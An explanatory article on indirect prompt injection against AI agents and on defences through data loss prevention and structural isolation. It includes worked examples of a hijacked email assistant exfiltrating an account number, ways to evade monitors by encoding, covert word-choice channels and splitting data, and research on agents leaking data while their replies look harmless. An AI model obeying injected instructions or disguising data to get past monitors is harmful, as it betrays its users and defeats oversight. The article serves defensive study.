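# Data loss prevention and structural isolation as defences against prompt injection

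## How text from a stranger comes to steer an AI agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Against a plain chatbot, the result is usually a wrong or offensive answer. The attack is more dangerous when developers connect the model to tools, because the model may then send mail or move money on a stranger's instructions.

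An AI agent is a language model that chooses and makes tool calls to carry out a user's task. A tool call is a request that has an effect outside the model, such as sending mail, fetching a web page or reading a file. The definition in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds that people check on agents far less often than the agents act. A bad tool call may therefore take effect before anyone looks at it.

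Data loss prevention (DLP) and structural isolation both work outside the model. DLP software checks data in use or in transit against rules on sensitive content, and blocks, redacts or logs whatever matches. Structural isolation is a design in which code prevents a stranger's text from determining or authorising privileged tool calls.

### The agent loop

Consider an email assistant that works for one person, Maria. It can read her inbox, send mail in her name and fetch web pages. It also holds her bank account number, which she gave it to fill in invoices. One morning she asks it to summarise her new mail.

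Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that runs inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Applied to Maria's request, the same cycle goes like this:

1. The agent's code assembles a prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the account number and Maria's request.
2. The code sends the prompt to the model, which processes it as a sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for words or parts of words) and generates new ones.
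3. The new tokens form either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here the model requests the new messages in the inbox.
4. The code carries out the request and appends the result, the full text of five emails, to the prompt.
5. The code sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, in this case the summary.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The developer's code, or Anthropic's servers for some tools, then runs the operation. Defenders can use this separation because ordinary code handles every request before it takes effect and can refuse to carry it out.

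The prompt grows as the task goes on. Each new version begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and when Maria sends a second message, the code includes the history of the first exchange. An email that enters the prompt at step 4 can therefore influence a tool call many steps later, after the assistant has finished with the email. The context window limits this growth: it is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call, input and output together. Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust the window by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, at which point Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

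### One stream of text

By the end of step 4, the prompt holds text from at least three kinds of author: the developer, Maria, and the people who wrote to her. An ordinary program would take these through separate inputs. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, points out that agents keep them in one shared memory with markers in between.

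The markers do have some effect. In OpenAI's interface, each item in the initial prompt has a role, and the roles rank from system down through developer and user to assistant. AI companies train models to follow such a ranking. But a marker is just more tokens in the same sequence, and nothing in the model's architecture forces it to follow the marker. Anthropic's interface even places tool results inside a message with the user's role, in blocks labelled as results.

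In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role markers determine which role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in the markers for different roles, then trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only from differences caused by the markers. The team then applied it to text written in the style of a user but marked as tool output. If the marker determined the role, the classifier should have put the probability of "tool output" near 100%. The probability was between roughly 9% and 20%, and the classifier mostly identified the text as the user's.

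The same measure predicted how often attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so it cannot directly show what happens in closed commercial models. Still, the results make it plausible that a sentence in an email can work like a sentence from Maria because the model responds more to how text sounds than to where it came from.

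### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison gave prompt injection its name. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) discussed examples by Riley Goodside, who had shown that a model told to translate a text would stop translating if the text contained a contrary instruction. This is direct injection, in which the attacker types into the application himself, in the user's turn.

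In indirect injection, the attacker never touches the application but leaves instructions in content that the agent will read while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's chat service, among other systems. They listed email as one way to deliver the instructions, and they foresaw attacks on personal assistants that, like Maria's, can read mail, access personal data and send mail. Such attacks are carried by untrusted content, which is any text the agent reads that neither the user nor the operator wrote.

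Suppose one of Maria's five emails comes from an attacker. Part of it addresses the assistant instead of Maria and asks it to send her account number to an outside address. Maria's request and the first four steps are the same as before, but at step 5 the model may produce a request to send mail instead of a summary. If it does, the code carries out the request, because it is well formed and the assistant has permission to send mail. On the next pass the model writes the summary, and Maria reads it without noticing anything wrong.

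This movement of private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. Removing the ability to send mail from Maria's assistant would not be enough to prevent it, because the assistant can also fetch web pages. Willison notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that can make a web request can pass stolen information to an attacker.

The email product Superhuman failed in almost this way. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes how, when it was asked to summarise recent mail, one hostile message led it to submit the content of dozens of other messages to a form the attacker controlled. Some of those messages contained financial, legal and medical information. The company has since issued a fix. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found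 phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

Estimates of how often such attacks work vary widely. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in which the attacker achieves his goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition run with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which tool call to aim for, an advantage few real attackers have. But in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's reply to the user also gave no sign of it.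 *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, found higher rates. Averaged across models without added defences, a model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromised, and a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

In a smaller test that points the other way, the developer Fernando Irarrázaval put a secret in an assistant's files and invited the public to extract it by email. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against revealing credentials or obeying commands in emails. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, thinks the strength of the model probably explains the result, and considers a patient attacker who exchanges twenty emails with the assistant more dangerous than someone who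 sends twenty variations at once. His test is good evidence that casual attacks on a strong, well-instructed model rarely work. It doesn't show how much a determined attacker could do, and even a very low success rate can be enough for someone who emails many targets.

### Who learns the data and who decides the action

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which concerns who learns a piece of data, from integrity, which for an agent concerns who decides what it does. The theft of Maria's account number violates both, since a stranger chose a tool call and then received the number.

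A leak of private data and a prompt injection can each happen without the other. If the assistant misreads Maria's request and puts the account number in a reply to the wrong client, confidentiality fails although no attacker was involved. The opposite case appears among the competition scenarios of Dziemian and colleagues. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a fake marketing message causes it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline. A defence that monitors only what leaves the system would not detect this attack, because no private data has gone anywhere.

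Researchers have mostly studied attacks on integrity. Of the 37 attack papers classified in Wang and colleagues' survey, 30 covered attacks on integrity, four on confidentiality and two on availability, meaning whether the system keeps working at all. These counts do not measure harm. Wang and colleagues also found that attacks on confidentiality increasingly begin by hijacking the agent's actions, as in Maria's case.

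### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure decades before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

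No component had malfunctioned, and the operating system had correctly found that the compiler was allowed to write to the directory. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the user and the operators and no way to keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that acts for someone who lacks that authority.

Maria's assistant fits the description. It has her authority to send mail. The attacker has no such authority, but the attacker's text reaches the component that decides how the assistant uses Maria's. A check on whether the assistant may send mail will pass even when the attacker's text prompted the email. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) therefore treat injection in an agent with tools as a problem of authorisation in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, whereas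 earlier defences tried to recognise bad content.

Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler, for each file, an unforgeable token that both identifies the file and grants the right to write to it. The user could then pass on only the rights he had. This works because the compiler's code can use one token for statistics and another for debugging output. A language model has no comparable place to keep two authorities separate, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

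### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The comparison in that title is with SQL injection, the best-known attack of the web era. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. Early websites often built a query by pasting a visitor's input into a prepared string, so a visitor who typed fragments of SQL could change what the query did. The parameterised query solved the problem. The programmer first sends the query with a placeholder, for example a request for the customer whose name is "?", and then supplies the name. The structure of the query is already fixed by then, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

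Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection when he named it, and hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data as separate parameters. One variant of GPT-3 already had two such inputs, but attacks through the data input still worked. In April 2023 he added that such a solution looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the architecture language models then used.

A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell which part of a query is a command and which part is a value. English has no such grammar, as Narisetty and colleagues explain, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. For example, Maria's business partner might email her, "please send the signed form to the accountant by Friday". This sentence is information about what the partner wants if Maria has asked her AI assistant to summarise her inbox, but it is an instruction if she has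 asked the assistant to deal with whatever her partner needs. No parser could sort it correctly without knowing what Maria intended.

David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they eliminated SQL injection. He advises them to limit what a successful attack can achieve by using safeguards in ordinary code to constrain the system's actions. He also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Maria's assistant would lose the power to send mail or fetch pages as soon as it opened a message from a stranger. The attacker's email could not then expose her account number, but the assistant would also be unable to answer a genuine new client.

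## What a data loss prevention policy checks and what it catches

Many organisations already run data loss prevention (DLP) software, ordinary code that can block data from leaving. It predates AI agents, and companies bought it mainly to stop employees from sending customer records to the wrong place. Vendors have since extended it to AI assistants. A DLP rule protects confidentiality by checking the content and its destination, regardless of who chose the action, so it applies equally to a careless employee and a hijacked agent.

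### How a rule reaches a decision

Microsoft publishes the definitions behind Purview, its collection of data security tools, which makes them a convenient example. Its pattern-based detectors go by the name of sensitive information types. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, a detector's pattern has four parts:

- The primary element is the value itself. A regular expression (a formula for a pattern of characters), a keyword list or a function finds it, sometimes with a checksum as a further test.
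- Supporting elements are evidence that the value is what it appears to be, such as the words "social security number" beside nine digits.
- Proximity is the greatest distance, in characters, between the value and that evidence.
- The confidence level is low, medium or high (65, 75 or 85), depending on how much evidence the software finds.

An administrator then writes a policy that links a detector, a confidence level and a minimum number of matches to an action, such as blocking the message or only logging it.

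Suppose a hotel clerk emails a colleague that a guest paid by Visa, and adds the card number and "expires 09/28". Under the definition in Microsoft's *Credit card number*, the check goes like this:

1. The software searches for 14 to 19 digits, with or without separators, in the pattern of a major card brand. It ignores numbers that banks reserve for testing.
2. It applies the Luhn check, a piece of arithmetic that catches typing errors. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. A valid number gives a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 shows the arithmetic: the doubled digits come to 22 and the others to 8, for a total of 30. Changing any one digit would make the number fail.
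3. It searches the surrounding 300 characters for a card term such as "Visa", a verification term such as "security code", or a date in the format of an expiry date.
4. If it finds at least one of these, the match has high confidence. Otherwise the confidence is low. The clerk's email contains a brand name and a date, so the confidence is high.
5. The software compares the confidence and the number of matches with the policy, and carries out the action if both are sufficient.

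The third step matters because the Luhn check is weak evidence by itself. Exactly one of the ten possible final digits passes, whatever the other digits are, so many of a company's long order numbers would pass by chance. Keywords reduce this problem but don't remove it, because Microsoft's verification terms include "transaction" and "reference number". An order number that looks like a card number will get high confidence if the sender calls it a reference number.

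A stricter setting produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. Microsoft suggests combining high confidence with a count of about five to ten matches, and low confidence with a count of 20 or more. A policy built this way would catch someone emailing a customer table, but it would let the clerk's single card number through. Microsoft has announced improved versions of more than 100 of the most widely used detectors from January 2027, and *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Information security and compliance, 2026) advises administrators to retest their policies because the new versions will match different things.

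### Other ways to recognise sensitive data

Exact data matching looks only for values from an organisation's own records, whereas a pattern finds anything that looks like a social security number. According to Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types*, the organisation prepares a table of up to 100 million rows, converts the values into salted hashes, which are one-way codes with random data mixed in, and uploads only the hashes. When the software inspects a message, it first uses an ordinary pattern to find candidate numbers. It then hashes each candidate, compares the result with the uploaded hashes, and checks whether other details from the table, such as a surname or date of birth, appear nearby.

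This method produces fewer false positives, but the main value must follow a pattern that an existing detector can find. A hospital could search for its patients' social security numbers and use their medical conditions as supporting evidence, but it could not start from the conditions because they don't follow such a pattern.

Document fingerprints work on whole texts, such as a standard contract or a patent application form. The software stores hashes of the document's wording and compares outgoing files with them. A completed copy of the form will match because most of the wording is the same, but a summary in new words probably won't.

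A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Highly Confidential", that a person or an automatic rule attaches to a file or email. The DLP rule checks only the tag, not the content, so it works equally well on a spreadsheet and a strategy memo. But it can't match any files in an unlabelled library, as Bertram (2026) points out in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*.

Trained classifiers are machine learning models that learn a category from examples. They can recognise documents with no fixed format, such as CVs and source code, but they return a probability, and it is hard to predict which documents they will misclassify. Other classifiers look for injected instructions instead of sensitive data, which is a separate task with its own failures.

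### Where the checks sit

An organisation can run these checks in several places, each covering different transfers. If an employee copies a spreadsheet of customers' card numbers to a USB stick, only software on the device can intervene. If he emails it, the mail server can inspect the attachment. If he uploads it to a public chatbot, the check belongs in a web gateway, which inspects the company's internet traffic. Purview's release notes, as copied by devicebase, describe a preview of this kind of check for AI applications that the company does not manage, though it covered only files.

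The company's own software may also send the spreadsheet to an outside AI provider. A model gateway, a server that relays every request to a language model, can inspect the spreadsheet on the way. Finally, the employee may ask a built-in assistant about a spreadsheet that is already stored in the same cloud service. In that case nothing crosses the company's network, so the check has to run inside the assistant.

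For an agent, the location of a check also determines which part of the loop it can inspect. A check on typed prompts covers the user's request but not the emails the agent reads afterwards. A model gateway receives the whole prompt on every model call, including the results of earlier tool calls. A mail server receives the message the agent sends, but not the text that led the agent to send it.

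The methods for recognising sensitive data are not available everywhere either. Microsoft lists exact data matching for DLP in Exchange mail, Teams chats, SharePoint, OneDrive and devices, but not Copilot.

### Accidents in known formats

DLP is most useful when someone accidentally discloses data in a known format. The hotel clerk has no reason to disguise the card number, so it appears as plain digits next to the word "Visa". Running the rule on every message takes little compute, and the same message always gets the same result. The rule also leaves a log of where the company's data goes.

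An AI assistant can cause the same kind of accident. A rule for account numbers on the mail server could stop Maria's assistant from sending hers to the wrong client, even though nobody anticipated that mistake. But Maria also sends the number to clients on purpose, in every invoice. A rule based only on content would block those emails too, unless someone added a list of approved recipients. Office software often handles such cases by warning the sender and letting them decide, which only helps if a person is sending the message.

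### Microsoft's policies for Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the files and emails that the user has permission to open. Without a DLP policy, Copilot and agents process every such document, whatever its classification, according to Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations*. Bertram gives the example of an analyst who can open confidential board papers because someone added a project group to the library three years ago. When the analyst asks about the latest quarter, Copilot summarises the papers.

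Microsoft documents three controls for Copilot:

| Control | Trigger | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the prompt | Sensitive data in the text the user types | Copilot gives no answer and runs no search |
| Block the web search | Sensitive data in the text the user types | Copilot sends nothing to outside search services and answers from internal data |
| Exclude labelled items | A chosen sensitivity label on a file or email | Copilot does not use the item's content, but may still cite the item |

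Administrators can easily confuse the first two. Bertram (2026) notes in *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* that they share a condition and a location and differ only in the action, so a copied rule can apply the wrong action.

The largest gap is uploaded files, because the first two controls check only what the user types. An employee who types one card number may get a refusal but can still upload a spreadsheet containing a thousand and have it analysed. This was still the case on 1 December 2026, when *Information security and compliance* reported that Microsoft had announced a preview of scanning for uploaded and linked files.

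The third control covers only emails dated January 2025 or later, and it does not cover calendar invitations. For files, it originally covered only those in SharePoint and OneDrive. According to Microsoft's *(Updated) DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing*, an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, including a laptop's own disk, was due to be complete by the end of June 2026. Excluded files can still appear as citations, so the user may see a revealing file name.

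The user also keeps access to the file, since the rule only limits what Copilot does with it. Bertram compares this with encrypting the file and withholding the right to extract text, which prevents Copilot from summarising it anywhere but also stops people from copying text out of it. Someone judging an installation should check whether the rules are active, because Microsoft's default policy for Copilot prompts starts in simulation mode and only logs what it finds.

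None of the three conditions applies to the text that Copilot writes, and an attacker's email with no label or card number would not trigger any of them. Microsoft has a fourth control that addresses injection more directly. It stops Copilot from using emails from outside the organisation in its answers, which Microsoft says is meant to reduce the risk that untrusted content influences them. The control is off by default. A preview was due to begin in June 2026, and Microsoft (2026) now expects general availability in June 2027. Although the control is labelled DLP, it resembles structural isolation because it removes outsiders' text from the model's input instead of looking for sensitive data. This would be a serious drawback for someone like Maria, whose clients all write from outside the organisation, because Copilot could not use their emails.

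Microsoft is extending the policies to its more agent-like products. In September, Microsoft (2026) listed the three controls as in development for Cowork, another of its AI assistants. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 2026) describes a further control for Cowork, expected in January 2027, that would exclude files already classified as sensitive even if nobody has labelled them. Microsoft has also announced DLP for agents that run on employees' own computers. Until it arrives, *Information security and compliance* recommends treating those agents as a new route for exfiltration and deciding which data must never leave through a prompt or a tool call.

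### A gateway at a payments company

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's model gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers and relays about 200 billion tokens a day to over 100 models. For projects that handle sensitive data, the gateway inspects each request before it reaches an outside provider. It combines pattern rules with a detection model, because whether a date or number is sensitive often depends on the words around it. PayPal trained the model for this purpose and hosts it itself.

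Each project's policy determines what the gateway does with a match. The gateway can block the request, or mask the sensitive part and send the rest. Masking sometimes makes the task impossible, since a model cannot apply an age limit to a masked date of birth. The gateway can also replace each value with a realistic substitute in the same format and restore the original in the model's answer, so the provider never receives the detected values. If the check cannot finish, the gateway does not send the request.

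Sasidharan and colleagues write that DLP "reduces exposure rather than guaranteeing that no sensitive value is ever sent", because detection is probabilistic and its accuracy varies with the type of data. They do not publish detection rates, so outsiders cannot judge how much it catches. The design also protects data only from the AI provider. Once the gateway has restored the original values, it has no control over what the application does with them. PayPal is still working on bringing agents and their tool calls under the same identity checks, policies and audits.

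### A written policy applied by a language model

Pattern matching cannot distinguish a live password from one copied out of a manual, but a language model often can from the context. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested a filter that intercepts what a developer types to a programming agent and sends it to a second model, together with a policy in plain language. The policy is 106 lines long and contains eight categories of sensitive content, criteria for each decision and twelve examples. The second model returns "allow", "block" or "review", and the filter blocks the prompt if the model does not answer within ten seconds.

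The team, from Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, generated 2,000 prompts from templates and split them so that the development and test data shared no templates. They fixed the policy before the final test on 927 prompts. With a 20-billion-parameter model built to classify content, the filter stopped 355 of 368 sensitive prompts, or 96.5%, counting "review" as a stop. It also wrongly stopped 3.0% of the harmless prompts (17). The "sensitive" group includes attempts to manipulate the filter as well as passwords and confidential business information.

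Much of the protection came from the written policy. When the same model received only a one-line instruction to classify the prompts, it stopped 60.1% of the sensitive ones. The choice of model mattered about as much. With the full policy, Llama 3.1 8B stopped 64.1% and wrongly blocked 14.7% of harmless prompts. The paper's abstract gives a range of 86.4–96.5% for the policy across four models, which excludes this result.

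The filter missed 13 sensitive prompts. Five referred to a credential without containing it, such as an instruction to use a key from the company's store, and four contained unmarked confidential business information. The harmless prompts it blocked were most often questions about how to replace passwords or keys safely. These errors suggest that the filter still relies partly on surface features, although it handles context better than pattern matching could.

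Park and colleagues used synthetic prompts, which the filter checks without the earlier conversation, and did not have anyone systematically try to defeat it. The most important limit for anyone protecting an agent is that they tested user prompts. An instruction hidden in an email reaches an agent through a tool result, and the resulting leak leaves through a tool call. This filter inspects neither, so the 96.5% is evidence about careless or mischievous users, not an estimate of how many injected agents the filter would stop.

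### When sensitive prompts are rare

About 40% of the test prompts were sensitive, and 95% of the filter's blocks were correct. Sensitive prompts are likely to be much rarer in ordinary use, so a smaller share of blocks would be correct even if the filter's error rates stayed the same.

Suppose developers send 10,000 prompts and 1% of them are sensitive. The filter stops about 97 of the 100 sensitive prompts. It also stops 3.0% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 297. Of the 394 blocks in total, only about a quarter are right. The same calculation for the other versions that Park and colleagues tested gives:

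| Model and form of policy | Sensitive prompts stopped, of 100 | Harmless prompts stopped, of 9,900 | Share of blocks that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, prose | 97 | 297 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, JSON | 93 | 129 | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prose | 86 | 178 | 33% |
| Ministral 8B, prose | 90 | 624 | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prose | 64 | 1,455 | 4% |

The JSON version of the policy had the same content as the prose version, but in a structured data format. At this base rate, switching from JSON to prose stops about four more sensitive prompts and 168 more harmless ones. Park and colleagues conclude that prose works better, but whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm a leak does and what happens after a block. A developer who can rephrase a question loses a minute, whereas an automated process may fail.

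PayPal's gateway handles millions of requests a day, and a 3% false positive rate would wrongly block 30,000 of every million harmless requests. PayPal sets its DLP policy separately for each project, partly because some projects can tolerate more false positives than others.

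## Why checks on outgoing data miss leaks directed by an attacker

Unlike the hotel clerk who emailed a card number, an attacker who steers an agent has a reason to disguise the data. He can make the agent rewrite the data in a form that no rule describes, split it so that no single message contains enough to match a rule, or send it by a route that the company's checks do not cover. He can also make the agent do harm without sending any private data.

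### The attacker chooses the form of the data

DLP rules look for data in the forms people normally use. Suppose Maria's mail server has a rule for her account number, and her hijacked assistant rewrites the number in a form that the attacker can turn back into digits. The rule's regular expression won't match it. Exact data matching also fails, because it starts from the same kind of pattern, and the rewritten number would have a different hash anyway. A sensitivity label may not help either, because it is attached to the file and does not automatically transfer to a sentence that the assistant copies into a web request.

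Defenders can write rules for common encodings, or decode messages before checking them. This stops the simplest attacks, but an attacker needs only one encoding that the defenders did not think of. Language models add to the options, since they can hide a secret in the choice of words in an otherwise ordinary paragraph.

Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, compared two ways of detecting such disguises. One reads the finished text, as DLP software does. The other reads the model's internal activity while it produces the text. The team made models disguise credentials in nine ways, ranging from letter substitution to paraphrase, then trained each detector on eight of the disguises and tested it on the ninth. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect detector scores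 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. These are the results for Qwen-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| Detector | What it reads | Average AUC | AUC on its worst disguise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word-frequency classifier | Finished text | 0.818 | 0.552 |
| DeBERTa, a small language model trained as a classifier | Finished text | 0.846 | 0.295 |
| Qwen-7B itself, used as a classifier | Finished text | 0.890 | 0.084 |
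| MIRAGE | Internal activity | 0.997 | 0.983 |

The text classifiers did fairly well on average but failed badly on certain disguises. A score below 0.5 means the detector scored harmless text as more suspicious than the attacks. The worst case matters more than the average because the attacker chooses the disguise.

The paper's abstract gives a starker comparison, with 0.918 for the monitor and 0.518 for detection from the output alone, but the two numbers come from different tests. The monitor scored 0.918 on 126 agent scenarios. The 0.518 is from a different collection of outputs, for a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. On that collection, MIRAGE scored 0.969, and simply measuring the share of digits in the text scored 0.874, so the output contains useful evidence even though perplexity is a poor detector. A regular expression, the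 usual tool of DLP, caught none of the attacks in one group of disguises, called spatial, while MIRAGE caught 90–100%.

The team ran the 126 scenarios, 81 attacks and 45 harmless tasks, on a Qwen-7B agent with tools for web access, code, email and files. MIRAGE takes one reading just before the model starts to write and another while it writes. The first is needed because the agent can use a code tool to encode the data, in which case the model does no encoding itself. With both readings, MIRAGE flagged 69 of the 81 attacks. The model refused 27 of the 81 by itself, so 69 is not the number of leaks prevented.

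The monitor can raise false alarms because it responds to encoding in general, and software often encodes harmless data, for example to attach a picture to an email. On 46 harmless encoding tasks, the false alarm rate was 0% with Qwen-7B, 18.8% with Mistral-7B and 100% with Phi-3.5. Recalibrating the monitor on 200 harmless examples brought Mistral's rate below 5%, but Revankar and colleagues consider Phi-3.5 unsuitable without retraining or a different kind of classifier. The monitor also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed commercial model cannot run it and can inspect only the text.

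Disguising the data also makes things harder for the attacker, because the model has to cooperate. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters usually refused, so it produced an encoded credential in only 35 of 1,266 attempts.

### Permitted behaviour can carry information

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from passing on data its user entrusts to it. Blocking the obvious routes is not enough, because a program can also signal through what Lampson called covert channels, those "not intended for information transfer at all". Metere (2026) applies the problem to agents in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*.

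Suppose the attacker writes to Maria as a possible client and her assistant replies. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, so it contains about 27 bits of information (log₂ 100,000,000). The assistant could encode the whole number in its reply by choosing between two suitable words in 27 places. Maria would see a polite email to someone she expects to write to. A list of approved recipients would let it through, and so would a scanner for account numbers. The timing, length or order of several messages could also carry information.

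Metere points out that no defence can reduce the leak to nothing, because an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or not sending it. He aims instead to make the rate so low that stealing a password or customer record takes impractically long. This requires a measure of the rate. Let X be the bit that the attacker hides and Y the bit that his partner recovers. The remaining capacity of the channel is their mutual information:

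I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of hidden and recovered bits. If hidden bits are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the capacity is 1 bit per hidden bit when the partner always recovers them correctly and 0 when he does no better than guessing. A partner who is right 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, still gets about 0.53 bits per hidden bit, so a defence that corrupts one bit in ten removes less than half of the channel's capacity.

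Metere's monitor removes invisible characters from outgoing text, puts the fields of structured data into a standard order, replaces synonyms with a fixed choice of word, and releases messages on a fixed schedule. It also keeps a budget for each destination and can delay or cancel suspicious messages once the budget runs out. This approach has an advantage over DLP because it does not depend on recognising the secret. Metere notes that researchers have built provably undetectable ways of hiding data in model-written text, so a defence that relies on detection alone will fail against them.

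To test the monitor, Metere wrote programs that hid random bits in text and matching programs that tried to recover them. With every step active, the text channels he tested had no remaining capacity. The default mode reduced capacity by an average of 60.2%, but four channels, which used spacing, punctuation, synonyms and blocks of encoded text, still carried all the hidden bits, although the monitor flagged every attempt.

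The default mode is weaker because the stronger steps also alter or delay legitimate messages. They could damage program code or a carefully laid-out table, and a fixed schedule slows every conversation. The monitor can also limit how much information an image's overall brightness carries, by default to 3 bits per image, but removing this channel completely would make the images useless.

Metere works for the company behind the software, and he wrote both the attacks and the defence. His zeros come from 20 trials of each hiding method he tried, and they are not evidence about other methods.

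### Splitting data across several messages

A rule that inspects messages one at a time cannot detect a match split across several messages. The card number rule described earlier requires at least 14 digits in a row, so half a card number does not match. Similarly, if a policy blocks only messages with five or more card numbers, an entire customer table will pass if it is sent one record per email.

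In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured this kind of attack on a small agent that used a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. In every run, a user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The agent's code added the page's title, description and text to the prompt, which also contained private data. The page included instructions to send the private data to the attacker in a web request.

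The team varied which of four parts of the page held the instructions, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instructions asked for the data whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of these runs (88%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages.

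In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer to the user was harmless. The agent summarised the page as requested but leaked the data through a tool call while doing so. Software that checks only the final answer would have missed nearly all of these leaks.

Splitting the data changed the results as follows:

| Result | Data sent whole | Data split into four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 240 | 240 |
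| Runs with at least one request to the attacker | 238 (99%) | 185 (77%) |
| Share of runs with sensitive data in the first request | 0.967 | 0.263 |

The last row is the paper's main evidence that splitting hides a leak. It overstates the effect because the small model often failed to carry out the longer instructions, and a failed attack also leaves no sensitive data in the first request. The difference is still large among the runs that sent something. About 34% of the split attacks showed sensitive data in the first request, compared with about 97% of the others.

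Under the paper's definition, a run counts if any fragment of the secret appears in the first request, so a split attack that sends its first piece should count. The figure of 0.263 for the first request may be low because the team's own test for sensitive data did not recognise the pieces, which would be the same failure a DLP rule has, but Lan and colleagues do not explain it. They also report 0.158 for the first three requests together, which cannot be right under the same definition, because those three include the first. The 0.158 figure is therefore best disregarded, and 0.263 is best treated as approximate.

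The published results do not include the share of split attacks in which all four pieces arrived, so it is unclear how often the attacker could have put the secret back together.

### What simple filters did in the same experiment

Lan and colleagues then added defences one at a time, again with 30 runs each. They used only attacks that sent the data whole, with the instructions in the body of the page. The keyword filter blocked web addresses containing words such as "password" or "token". The entropy filter blocked values that looked random, as keys and passwords often do.

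| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Written rule against obeying web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Written rule and markers | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |

Neither content filter let any leaks through, so this experiment does not show simple filters failing. But the attacks were plain, and the secret in the paper's worked example contains words that the keyword filter blocks, which a real password usually doesn't. Zero leaks in 30 runs is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10%.

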